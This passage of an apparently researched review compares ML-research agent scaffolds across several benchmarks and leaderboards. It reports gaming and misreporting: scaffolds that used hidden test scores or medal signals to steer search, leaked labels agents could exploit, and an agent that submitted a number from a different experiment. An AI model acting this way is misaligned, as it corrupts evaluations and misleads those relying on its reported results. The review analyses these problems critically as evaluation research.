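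The lead is less certain to hold on other tasks. If the 18 tasks are treated as a sample of research problems, the standard error of the lead grows to about 0.030, because the gaps vary so much from task to task. One task, building an image classifier that does not reveal which pictures it was trained on, has a particularly large effect. AI Scientist v2, AIDE and Autoresearch scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on it, and the other three agents scored 0.03 or less. Without this task, AIDE and OpenEvolve are level.

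Scores also vary widely between rounds on some tasks. On one continual learning task, AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339, and its best round reached 0.727. With only one run per agent, the agents could rank in almost any order on that task.

### Whether greedy search suits some tasks better

Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when small edits often help, because the gains add up. When most edits fail, a greedy agent gets stuck, while an agent with several branches may still make progress on one of them.

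To check this, they calculated an "opportunity density" for each task and split the tasks into nine dense and nine sparse ones. Autoresearch had the highest average on the dense tasks (0.349), but its average on the sparse tasks (0.035) was well below AI Scientist v2's (0.067).

However, this density does not measure how often small edits help. It is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_{k \in P} \text{imp}_k}{\sum_{k \in P} d_k/d_{\max}}$$

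where $\text{imp}_k$ is the improvement over the starting code at step $k$, $d_k$ is the distance of the new code from the starting code, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such distance in the run. The set $P$ contains only the steps that beat the starting code, so failed edits don't count at all. Suppose that 5 of 100 edits succeed on task A, each by 0.30, and 90 of 100 succeed on task B, each by 0.03. If all the edits are equally far from the starting code, task A gets ten times the density of task B, even though edits help far more often on task B.

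The density is therefore closer to a measure of how large the gains were. It is low when the starting code leaves little room for improvement. One task, detecting unfamiliar images, has a starting score of 0.930 out of 1, so no agent can gain more than 0.070. The task counts as sparse, yet Autoresearch did best on it, with a gain of 0.057.

Autoresearch's deficit on the sparse tasks also comes almost entirely from two of them. AI Scientist v2 beat it by 0.178 on ColoredMNIST, where a misleading link between a digit's color and its label reverses in the test data, and by 0.110 on a task about learning from unlabelled images. The two agents average 0.036 and 0.035 on the other seven sparse tasks. This split of the tasks is therefore weak evidence for the explanation, though the explanation may still be right.

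### The AdaptiveSearch test

Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts out exactly like Autoresearch. Once it has completed at least 51 steps, it checks how much its best validation result has improved over the last 50. If the normalized gain is 0.025 or less, it stops searching greedily, opens up to three branches from its best programs, and works on the branches in turn. Each branch's first idea must use a different kind of method.

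AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208, above AI Scientist v2 (0.193) and Autoresearch (0.192). It nearly matched Autoresearch on the dense tasks (0.345 against 0.349) and scored about twice as high on the sparse ones (0.071 against 0.035), as the hypothesis predicts.

The overall lead is small, though. If AdaptiveSearch's standard error is similar to Autoresearch's, the 0.016 difference between them has a standard error of about 0.014.

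AdaptiveSearch's advantage is even smaller in direct comparisons. An agent's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other agents in which it has the better test result. AdaptiveSearch's was 58.6%, and Autoresearch and AI Scientist v2 each had 56.2%. These rates correspond to 190 and 182 wins out of 324 comparisons (18 tasks, three rounds and six opponents). Before AdaptiveSearch was added, Autoresearch's win rate was 57.4%, which corresponds to 155 wins out of 270. Autoresearch must therefore have won 27 of its 54 comparisons with AdaptiveSearch, so AdaptiveSearch won at most half of them.

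The test also reused the 18 tasks that had suggested the idea. A strategy designed around results on a set of tasks will tend to do well on that set, even if it has no advantage elsewhere. AdaptiveSearch also had some information from the earlier runs. In its second phase, it checks how far each branch has moved from the starting code and may prompt the model to try something deeper. It compares that distance with the largest that any of the six agents had reached on the same task, which would not be available for a new task.

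Finally, AdaptiveSearch adds the switch, the branches, the demand for different methods and the extra guidance all at once. A stronger test would use new tasks and include a version with only the switch.

### What successful runs had in common

Zou and colleagues also measured 12 features of each run and calculated their rank correlations with the final test improvement. The table shows eight of them, with an asterisk where the p-value is below 0.05:

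| Feature of the run | All tasks | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the improvement curve | +0.78* | +0.83* | +0.59* |
| Step of the first improvement | −0.29* | −0.44* | +0.02 |
| Largest distance from the starting code | +0.12* | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Spread over many directions | −0.14* | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Share of the gain in the second half | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.24* |
| Number of distinct solutions per valid step | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
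| Tokens | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Hours | −0.09 | +0.17* | +0.07 |

They conclude that early improvement and a search that goes far in a few directions go with success, while diversity and cost do not.

The strongest correlation is partly built in. The area under the curve is the average, over all 100 steps, of the best validation improvement so far:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100} \max_{s \le t} I_{\text{val}}(s)$$

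where $I_{\text{val}}(s)$ is the normalized validation improvement at step $s$. The last value in this average is the validation improvement of the very program that goes on to the final test. Suppose two agents each make a single improvement at step 21, one of 0.3 and the other of 0.1. Their areas are 0.24 and 0.08, although neither was earlier than the other. Zou and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but think that it explains only part of the correlation.

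The step at which a run first improves doesn't have this problem, and it supports the idea that starting early helps on dense tasks. On sparse tasks the correlation disappears, and runs that made more of their gain in the second half did better.

Pooling different tasks can also distort a correlation. Longer runs did slightly worse overall but slightly better within each half, because the sparse tasks took longer and allowed smaller gains. The evidence on distance and direction has a similar weakness, since neither correlation is significant within either half. With 12 features tested, it is also not surprising to find one or two p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

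Distance may also partly reflect the length of the code. To measure distance, Zou and colleagues split the code into chunks, used a language model to turn each chunk into a vector and added up the vectors. An agent that adds a lot of code therefore moves away from the start, probably in much the same direction each time, even if the underlying method changes little.

The cost result applies only to agents that run the same number of experiments. AI Scientist v1 used the most tokens (2.3 million per run) and shared last place, so extra planning alone did not improve performance. The result is compatible with the large gains from more GPUs in AIRA2, where the extra hardware allowed more experiments.

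### Why AIRA came last

AIRA beat AIDE on MLE-bench in tests by AIRA's developers, but on FML-bench AIDE came third and AIRA last. The privacy-attack task accounts for 0.029 of the 0.046 gap between them, but it does not fully explain AIRA's low ranking, because AIRA also had the lowest win rate, 28.4%.

AIRA's lead on MLE-bench may be smaller than its developers' results suggest. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran AIRA and AIDE on all 75 competitions with the same models and hardware, as baselines for their own scaffold. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIRA won medals in 24.4 ± 1.2% of attempts and AIDE in 23.1 ± 0.4%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 37.8 ± 2.5% and 32.4 ± 2.5%. Neither gap is as large as two standard errors of the difference.

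The shared editor could explain part of the reversal. AIRA's measured advantage over AIDE came mostly from its operators, which write both the plan and the code. On FML-bench, AIRA kept its tree search and its prompts for ideas, but the shared editor wrote the code. AIDE also lost its own code-writing step, so the change puts AIRA at a disadvantage only if AIRA's step was better. AIDE also needed fewer adaptations than AIRA, and AIDE's lead developer, Zhengyao Jiang, is a co-author of the FML-bench paper.

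The limit of 100 steps is not unusually low, since the MLE-bench runs that Audran-Reiss and colleagues collected average about 109 programs each. But failures hurt an agent more under a limit on steps than under a limit on hours. In their Jigsaw example, a faulty program crashed after 31 seconds, and the repaired version ran for two hours. The crash took up almost none of the available time, but on FML-bench it would have used one of the 100 steps. About 21% of AIRA's steps gave no valid result, compared with 11% of AIDE's. The failure rate can't be decisive, however, because AI Scientist v2 lost 27% of its steps and still came first.

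A limit on steps also removes the benefit of choosing quick experiments. The tree search in MARS multiplies a program's normalized score by $(t/L)^{-0.07}$, where $t$ is its running time and $L$ is the time limit, so halving the running time raises the adjusted score by about 5%. On MLE-bench Lite, Chen and colleagues found that this rule did better than greedy search or ordinary Monte Carlo tree search in the same scaffold. The rule would have no such advantage on FML-bench, where a five-minute experiment and a 40-minute one each count as one step.

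The tasks also differ. On MLE-bench, agents have to write their first program themselves, and AIRA's prompts help by asking for simple solutions before complex ones. On FML-bench, every agent starts with working code. Running the adapted versions of AIRA and AIDE on MLE-bench would show whether the tasks or the adaptations caused the reversal.

### Why diversity helped in one study and not in the other

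Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that more diverse agents won more medals, while Zou and colleagues found almost no link between distinct solutions and improvement. The two studies measured diversity differently. Audran-Reiss and colleagues looked at the kinds of machine learning model in an agent's first few drafts. Zou and colleagues grouped all the working versions in a run by the similarity of their code, so two programs that train the same kind of network can fall into different groups. Autoresearch runs averaged about three groups, and OpenEvolve runs about seven.

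The base models probably matter more. Audran-Reiss and colleagues compared six models of differing strength, and those differences may account for much of the correlation they found. Every agent on FML-bench used GPT-5.4, so differences in model strength could not contribute to a correlation there.

The starting point differs too. In Audran-Reiss and colleagues' experiment with low-diversity prompts, variety helped partly because it made agents less likely to end up with nothing to submit. This benefit is smaller when the agent starts with working code.

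The earlier, eight-task version of *FML-bench* linked diversity to success on several tasks, but it scored each agent by its best test result at any step, so more varied attempts gave an agent more chances of a lucky high score. Low diversity also partly meant few attempts, because AI Scientist v1 completed all of its steps, while AIDE completed between 54% and 69% and Claude Code only 7%. AI Scientist v1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on four of the eight tasks in that version. In the later, 18-task version, which chose the final program by its validation score, AI Scientist v1 tied for last place.

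## What the public MLE-bench leaderboard shows

Zou and colleagues could compare six search strategies because they ran every agent themselves. The public MLE-bench leaderboard covers many more scaffolds, but its data are observational because each developer ran its own agent, chose the model and hardware, and decided whether to publish the result.

The leaderboard is a table in the benchmark's code repository. Developers sent in grading reports, usually from three runs, and OpenAI's maintainers added a row. Between October 2024 and March 2026, the top score in the main table rose from 17.1% to 64.4%.

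The maintainers paused submissions on 24 April 2026, according to *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), a May request to add another agent. The leading Lite scores that *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) copied from the leaderboard in June still dated from February. The maintainers had also announced a second version of the benchmark, with repaired competitions and a column to separate old results from new ones.

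Developers have since published papers reporting higher scores on the original 75 competitions. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.2% for two commercial models that take turns working on the same files. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0% for the agent Praxist.

### Entries with the same model and time limit

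The table groups leaderboard entries from the spring of 2026 by main model and time limit. It leaves out the GPT-4o entries, which come from the original three-scaffold experiment. The GPUs range from the slower A10 and V100 to the much faster H100 and H200. The A800 is similar to the A100.

| Model and time limit | Scaffold | GPU | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 24 hours | AIDE | A10 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
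| | R&D-Agent | V100 | 22.4 ± 0.5 |
| o3, 24 hours | R&D-Agent (also GPT-4.1) | V100 | 30.2 ± 0.9 |
| | AIRA-dojo | H200 | 31.6 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 12 hours | ML-Master | A100 | 29.3 ± 0.8 |
| | InternAgent | A800 | 36.4 ± 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 hours | Famou-Agent | A800 | 43.6 ± 0.9 |
| | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | Two A100s | 44.0 ± 1.3 |
| | Famou-Agent 2.0 | A800 | 59.6 ± 0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 12 hours | PiEvolve (also GPT-5) | H100 | 52.0 ± 0.8 |
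| | MLEvolve | H200 | 61.3 ± 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 24 hours | Leeroo (also GPT-5) | H100 | 50.7 ± 1.3 |
| | MARS | A100 | 56.0 ± 1.5 |
| | PiEvolve (also GPT-5) | H100 | 61.3 ± 0.8 |
| | MARS+ | Two H100s | 62.7 ± 0.8 |
| | Famou-Agent 2.0 | A800 | 64.4 ± 1.2 |

The gap between the best and worst entry in a group ranges from 1.4 points with o3 to 16.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the larger gaps are many times their standard errors, so random variation between runs does not explain them.

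The two DeepSeek-R1 entries come closest to a fair comparison because they used the same model, the same number of hours and similar GPUs. InternAgent leads ML-Master by 7.1 points, with a standard error of 1.4. Its lead is 13.6 points on the low-complexity competitions and 6.1 on the medium ones, and the two scaffolds tie on the hardest. However, InternAgent's developers submitted three months after ML-Master's and had a published score to beat.

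The widest gap between entries that use the same model is between two versions of Baidu's Famou-Agent scaffold. Its score rose 16 points in under three months, with the same listed hardware. Changing a scaffold can evidently raise its leaderboard score a great deal, but a dispute over Famou-Agent's use of test scores makes this example hard to interpret.

### One scaffold with successive models

The leaderboard lists Microsoft's R&D-Agent scaffold with three generations of OpenAI models. It scored 22.4% with o1-preview, 30.2% with o3 and GPT-4.1, and 35.1% with GPT-5. This rise of 12.7 points is smaller than the gap between scaffolds that use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might suggest that the scaffold matters more than the model.

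But the GPT-5 result is probably too low. R&D-Agent had only 12 hours with GPT-5, compared with 24 with the earlier models. Chen and colleagues, who developed MARS, also list R&D-Agent's rate of valid submissions with GPT-5 as 53.3% with a standard error of zero, which means it made valid submissions in exactly 40 of 75 competitions in each of the three runs. The rates for low- and medium-complexity competitions also didn't vary between runs. Random failures would rarely produce such identical rates, so the other 35 competitions were probably missing from the reports.

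R&D-Agent won medals in about two thirds of the 40 competitions with valid files. If it had also won medals in a fifth of the other 35, its score would have been 44%. The series therefore can't show how much GPT-5 improved on o3 in this scaffold.

### Hours, hardware and helper models

Some developers entered the same scaffold under two sets of conditions, which shows roughly how much the conditions matter. PiEvolve's medal rate rose by 9.3 points when its time limit went from 12 to 24 hours. MARS+, which runs two MARS search trees at once on two H100s, scored 6.7 points higher than MARS with one tree on an A100. Both differences are about as large as InternAgent's lead over ML-Master. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found an even larger gain in their ablation when they used eight GPUs instead of one.

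Differences in hardware can also hide a scaffold effect. AIRA-dojo and R&D-Agent score nearly the same when both use o3, but AIRA-dojo ran on a much faster GPU and R&D-Agent also used a second model. Either scaffold might score higher if both had the same resources.

Some entries use models besides the main one listed. PiEvolve and Leeroo used GPT-5 and a smaller GPT-5 model for some modules. Disarray, which reached 77.8%, combined four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so no other entry has a comparable set of models.

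### Missing runs and knowledge from outside

The leaderboard's grading tool can count missing runs as failures, a practice called padding. hundredwz (2026) used this option in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, and the leaderboard also marks the scores of PiEvolve, Leeroo and a few others as padded. A padded score is a lower bound on what the agent would have scored if no runs were missing. Padding can also make the standard error too small, because a competition missing from all three runs adds no variation between them.

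Leeroo's figures show how misleading this can be. In Chen and colleagues' table, Leeroo's agent has the same rate, 50.7%, for valid submissions, above-median results and medals, so every valid submission in the reports won a medal. Other scaffolds with Gemini 3 Pro made valid submissions in more than 80% of attempts, so Leeroo's agent probably wrote valid files in many of the remaining competitions too, but the reports don't include them.

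Several entries start with knowledge about competitions like those in the test. Chen and colleagues report that Famou-Agent has an expert knowledge base, and that ML-Master 2.0 first worked through 407 Kaggle competitions to build "prior wisdom". A stored recommendation to use a particular image network is part of the scaffold, but a score that depends on it is weak evidence of how well the scaffold searches.

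Skills saved from earlier work may raise an agent's score considerably. *Why Solve It Twice?* describes HASTE, an agent that saves and reuses such skills. A single pass without saved skills won medals in 9 of the 22 Lite competitions, while HASTE won medals in 17 after a campaign of several phases. The comparison overstates the effect of the skills if the campaign also gave the agent more attempts at the same competitions.

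Even a scaffold without a knowledge base can benefit from its developers' experience with the benchmark. All 75 competitions and their graders are public, so a developer can test a design, read the failures, change the prompts and repeat. Since developers choose which results to submit, the leaderboard contains few of the designs that didn't work.

### Leaked labels

Some MLE-bench competitions give away the answers in the files that the agent receives. The maintainers list four:

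- In Random Acts of Pizza, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed, and one field names the giver if there was one.
- In a gesture-recognition competition, the public test files contain the labels.
- In a smartphone-positioning competition, the log files make a perfect score trivial.
- In a competition about finding structures in kidney images, accompanying data files allow a nearly perfect score.

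An agent could exploit these fields without intending to cheat, since looking for informative columns is ordinary data science. Four competitions are worth at most 5.3 points on the full benchmark. Only one of them, the pizza competition, is in Lite, where it is worth 4.5 points. Leaks could therefore change the order of close entries but cannot explain the 16-point gap with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They also probably don't explain R&D-Agent's lead over AIDE with o1-preview, which is 5.3 points overall but 12.3 points on Lite, far more than one leaked competition could add.

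In early 2026, the leaderboard had a "known leakage" column, which the maintainers ticked when developers reported that their own agent used leaked test labels. The maintainers did not check each agent's code, so a dash meant only that nobody had reported a leak. The two ticked entries were Disarray and LoongFlow.

### Scaffolds that use the test score

MLE-bench's checker does not show agents their scores, but a developer who has the benchmark also has the grader and the hidden answers, and can connect the grader to the scaffold. The agent would then improve its programs using the data meant for its final evaluation.

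LoongFlow's submission in February 2026 started the dispute. In the discussion of hundredwz's request, the user AtrixTang objected that LoongFlow graded each new program against the test answers and used the score to choose which programs to develop. AtrixTang said the LoongFlow team had acknowledged this earlier, and asked for a separate leaderboard. The maintainer Joe Needham replied that submitters did not have to provide source code or full details of the method, and added the entry. The maintainers later moved LoongFlow and Disarray, whose developers had reported test-score feedback themselves, to a separate table.

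In March, another user filed a complaint that two agents still in the main table did something similar. The user argued for putting all entries back in one table, with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-score feedback.

The evidence against Leeroo is stronger than the evidence against the other agent because it is documented. Chen and colleagues list a setting for Leeroo that stops a run early once the official grader awards any medal. An agent with this rule does not have to guess which of its programs is best, because the run ends as soon as one earns a medal.

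The claim about Famou-Agent remains an allegation. The complaint quotes code from its public repository that gives each program a fitness of

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} + m$$

where $s$ is the score on the hidden test data (with the sign reversed for measures of error) and $m$ is 0 without a medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. If an accuracy of 0.86 earned bronze and 0.85 earned nothing, the fitness would jump from 0.70 to 1.70. A search that favours programs with high fitness would then concentrate on the one that wins a medal.

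The Famou-Agent team had said in an earlier discussion that its agent received feedback only from a separate validation set. According to the complaint, the repository contained no code for such a set, and the team emptied the repository on 15 March. However, the quoted code belongs to an example for a single competition and may not be the code behind the leaderboard entries. BenMyoung noted in March, in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, that the link for Famou-Agent 2.0 led to version 1. Logs of the submitted runs could settle the question, but nobody has published them.

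The effect on scores could be large. Toledo and colleagues gained 9 to 17 points on Lite by letting the test score guide both the search and the final choice. A similar gain on the full benchmark would exceed Famou-Agent 2.0's lead over MARS with Gemini 3 Pro.

Using the test score only to choose the final submission may now matter less. Li and colleagues found that 330 of 450 attempts with newer models produced at least one program good enough for a medal, and the agents submitted such a program in 319 of those. Choosing the best program every time would have raised the medal rate by only 2.4 percentage points.

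Later comparisons have not resolved the matter. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) follows the leaderboard's rule and leaves entries that used test-set feedback out of its results table. The table still includes Famou-Agent and Leeroo's scaffold, which stayed in the leaderboard's main table.

### Two requests that the pause left open

BenMyoung submitted CobraAgent, from the company Dalpha, with a medal rate of 79.1%, well above that of the main table's leader. Other users asked how it worked and found that its file-checking tool ran the full grader, which prints the score and the medal cutoffs. BenMyoung replied that the tool passed only "valid" or "invalid" to the agent. The published wrapper code is consistent with this, but the function it calls is not public.

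CobraAgent also won medals in AI4Code, a competition to restore the order of cells in a programming notebook. It scored between 0.855 and 0.861, above the bronze cutoff of 0.853. No other agent on the leaderboard had scored above 0.836. A user found that the published program shared six design choices with the winning Kaggle solution from 2022, and pointed out that a language model could have learned them from public text during training. If it did, the scores would partly reflect what the model memorized rather than the scaffold.

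warlockee's request for the agent Orze includes a declaration that the scaffold shows the agent no signals from the hidden test set. It reports medals in 20 of 22 Lite competitions, from a single run. But its list includes Spaceship Titanic, which is not part of Lite, in place of the New York taxi-fare competition, which is. The grader gave Orze no medal for the taxi task, a result that warlockee blames on a fault in the grader. On the official list, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4%.

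### The MARS reruns

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues reran AIDE and AIRA-dojo and ran their own scaffold, MARS, under the same conditions. Each attempt had 24 hours, one A100 and 12 processor cores, and no scaffold had a prepared knowledge base or ran searches in parallel.

| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Medals per 100 valid submissions, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
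| AIDE | 23.1 ± 0.4 | 32.4 ± 2.5 | 39 |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4 ± 1.2 | 37.8 ± 2.5 | 38 |
| MARS | 43.1 ± 1.6 | 56.0 ± 1.5 | 57 |

The gap between scaffolds remains large under these conditions. MARS scored 20.0 points above AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.6 points above it with Gemini 3 Pro. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro added between 9 and 13 points, depending on the scaffold. MARS with Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored higher than AIDE and AIRA-dojo did with Gemini 3 Pro, though its 5.3-point lead over AIRA-dojo is less than two standard errors.

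There is no clear sign that MARS suits one of the models better. Its advantage over AIDE grew by 3.6 points with Gemini 3 Pro, but the standard error of that change is 3.4 points.

The controlled runs also span a wider range of scores (24 points) than the leaderboard's 24-hour entries with Gemini 3 Pro (14 points). Developers seldom submit an old scaffold with a new model, so the leaderboard has no entry for AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro. This self-selection can make scaffolds look more similar than they are.

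Besides its time-aware search, MARS divides a solution into several files and keeps a list of lessons from earlier attempts. It has no prepared knowledge base, but before the search begins, one of its agents looks for suitable model designs on the web. Some of MARS's lead may therefore come from outside information, since the published comparison does not isolate the effect of this step.

Extra spending on model calls is a weaker explanation. MARS cost more than AIRA-dojo ($60.50 against $39.00), but a four-hour version of MARS cost $9.60 and still scored 28.4%, above AIRA-dojo's 24.4% after 24 hours.

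The winning scaffold's developers ran this comparison themselves, as with ARG and AiScientist. AIRA-dojo's rate of valid submissions on Lite with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89.4 ± 8.4%, matches three runs with 22, 21 and 16 valid submissions, so one run seems to have gone badly. If the missing submissions had won medals as often as the valid ones, AIRA-dojo's score on Lite would rise from 40.9% to about 46%, still far below MARS's 68.2%.

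The reruns support the leaderboard's broad result that a newer scaffold can score far above an older one with the same model. They do not support the exact order at the top. MARS's controlled result with Gemini 3 Pro is also its official entry, but the experiment did not include Famou-Agent 2.0, PiEvolve or MLEvolve. These three lead MARS by 5 to 8 points, which is about as much as MARS+ gained from better hardware.

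### Leaderboard scaffolds with newer models

Li and colleagues later tested two other leaderboard scaffolds, MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0, together with ScienceFlow. They used 16 competitions and two successive DeepSeek models, and turned off the scaffolds' prepared knowledge about particular tasks. They also ran DeepSeek's own general-purpose coding scaffold:

| Scaffold | Hours | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (%) |
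|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 6 | 16.7 | 77.1 |
| ScienceFlow | 24 | 25.0 | 68.8 |
| MLEvolve | 12 | 18.8 | 50.0 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 | 6.3 | 37.5 |

MLEvolve scored higher than ML-Master 2.0 with both models, as it does on the leaderboard. The percentages suggest that each scaffold had one run per task. If so, each lead is two competitions out of 16.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised scaffolds lose their value as models improve, which they call "harness staleness". The results with V4.1-Flash fit this idea, since DeepSeek's own scaffold beat ML-Master 2.0 by 40 points in a quarter of the time. But the 16 competitions are unusual. With DeepSeek's scaffold, the newer model gained 60 points on them but only 28 points over all 75 competitions (from 33.3% to 61.3%), which implies a gain of about 19 points on the other 59. Whatever the reason for choosing the 16, a subset on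 which DeepSeek's scaffold improved so much will make rival scaffolds appear to fall behind.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026), by contrast, reports that its specialised search scaffold, OpenMLE-Evo, did better on MLE-bench Lite than general coding agents using the same model, across several model families. With the paper's own 35-billion-parameter model, OpenMLE-Evo had a medal rate of 60.6%, against 53.0% for an evolutionary version of AIRA. Over three runs of 22 competitions, that difference would be five medals out of 66, which could be due to chance.

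## Commercial coding agents compared with simple scaffolds

Many evaluators test models in plain scaffolds, while model developers sell far more heavily engineered coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If these agents get much more out of the same model, tests in plain scaffolds understate what the model can do. METR found no such advantage in February 2026, and several later comparisons found small or inconsistent differences. For some combinations of model and task, however, the choice of scaffold still changes the score by 20 points or more, and the commercial agent does not always score higher.

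### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, the task length (in working time for a human expert) at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come from RE-Bench, a larger set called HCAST and a group of shorter software tasks. RE-Bench covers machine learning research, while HCAST also includes cybersecurity, general software engineering and reasoning. METR compared overall time horizons, which could hide an effect limited to the machine learning tasks.

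METR mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe goes through three stages before every action:

1. An advisor, which is a separate call to the model, suggests a strategy.
2. Several actors each propose a next action, working in parallel.
3. Several raters compare the proposals, and Triframe carries out only the one with the highest rating.

Suppose a training script has crashed. The advisor suggests finding the cause before changing anything. One actor proposes reading the log, another proposes a smaller batch of data, and a third proposes rewriting the script. If the raters prefer reading the log, Triframe opens it, and the three stages begin again with the new information. Triframe therefore searches over single actions, whereas AIDE searches over complete programs.

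The commercial tools have simpler loops than Triframe. METR describes Codex as similar to ReAct with a better file editor, and Claude Code as a simple loop that can start subagents to search code or plan. Their prompts are much more elaborate, and the companies have optimised the tools for their own models. The comparison therefore mainly tests prompts, tools and tuning.

METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with its earlier ones for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

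A bootstrap sample is a set of results drawn at random from the original ones, with replacement, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. Recalculating both time horizons for many such samples shows how much the winner depends on which tasks were in the test. A figure of 50.7% means that each agent was ahead in about half the samples. At 14.5%, Triframe was ahead in about six samples out of seven, which favors Triframe but is well below the 97.5% that a conventional two-sided test would require.

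These percentages show how often one scaffold was ahead, but not by how much. A figure near 50% can come from a small, precisely measured difference or from an estimate near zero with large uncertainty. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large, consistent advantage for the commercial tools than against a moderate one.

The test was also hard for the commercial tools because METR compared each one with whichever of its own two scaffolds had done better with the same model in preliminary measurements. That was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

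### The token check and the failures

METR gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5's performance showed no clear plateau as it approached the limit, which suggested that more tokens might help. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts show some habits better suited to interactive use than to automated testing. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report and an offer to do more, although no user was there to answer. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of a task that allowed a limited number of queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

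METR lists several reasons why the commercial tools might do better than its results suggest. Its software for running them was still rough, some requests timed out, and prompting them not to give up early might have helped moderately. It also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version specialised for coding, which may work better in Codex. METR doubted that the specialised model would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be sizeable.

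An earlier METR evaluation makes a large gain from specialisation less likely. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model in the specialised line, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex. METR treated the comparison as preliminary because the two sets of tasks were not identical. It suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different workflows.

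### The objection from everyday use

In April 2026, critics of METR argued that its chart underestimated the best available systems because it left out Claude Code and Codex. Programmers had noticed a large improvement in late 2025, and the critics credited much of it to the tools rather than the models. A reader pointed out that METR had already tested both tools and found no significant difference. The critics corrected their article, and a METR employee confirmed the tests.

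The correction settles the factual claim, but the programmers' experience may still be accurate. METR's agents work alone on self-contained tasks, while a programmer using Claude Code can correct a bad plan, answer a question or ask for another attempt. A tool could be much better at working with a person without being better at working alone. METR now tests scaffolds on a small development set before each full evaluation and lists Claude Code and Codex among the candidates.

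### Reproducing published results

A June 2026 experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between scaffolds on a task closer to everyday research. It used 39 tasks from a corrected version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a result from a published paper. The agent receives the paper's code and data and a basic description, but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to get the code running and answer questions about the output.

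They ran three models in the vendor's own tool (Claude Code or Codex) and in two open-source scaffolds, OpenCode and CORE-Agent. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 39:

| Base model | Vendor's tool | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 35 | 32 | 32 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 32 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 33 | 20 |

With GPT-5.4, Codex solved 17 more tasks than CORE-Agent, a gap of 44 percentage points that is too large to plausibly be due to chance. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent solved every task and Claude Code missed three, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 solved nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 when both ran in CORE-Agent, but the two models were only one task apart in their vendors' own tools.

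The same model also used different methods in different scaffolds. Opus 4.6 read an answer from a picture of a graph in 3% of cases in Claude Code and 31% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 did so in 1% of cases in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. Reading a graph succeeded 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code and used the picture instead.

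Agents also fixed errors directly more often in Codex (82% of the time) than in CORE-Agent (49%). When agents found the cause of an error and fixed it, they succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 68% when they rewrote the program from scratch. Agents may rewrite more often on hard tasks, but the gap in success rates was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred.

Some of CORE-Agent's problems seem to come from its setup rather than its design. On one task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. When Opus 4.6 encountered a similar fault, it replaced the links with correct ones and solved the task. A scaffold fault can therefore make one model fail a task while another needs only a few extra steps.

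Scaffolds with equal scores can solve different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in OpenCode and 32 in CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. The scaffold probably does not account for all 12 differences, because the reasoning settings also differed and some outcomes would probably change if the same scaffold ran twice.

### Performance optimization

An October 2026 experiment on speeding up software points the other way. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, took seven applications made of many small services and deliberately slowed them down in 65 ways. An agent had two hours to restore the speed without breaking anything. The score is

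$$S = 100 \times \frac{L_D - L_O}{L_D - L_R}$$

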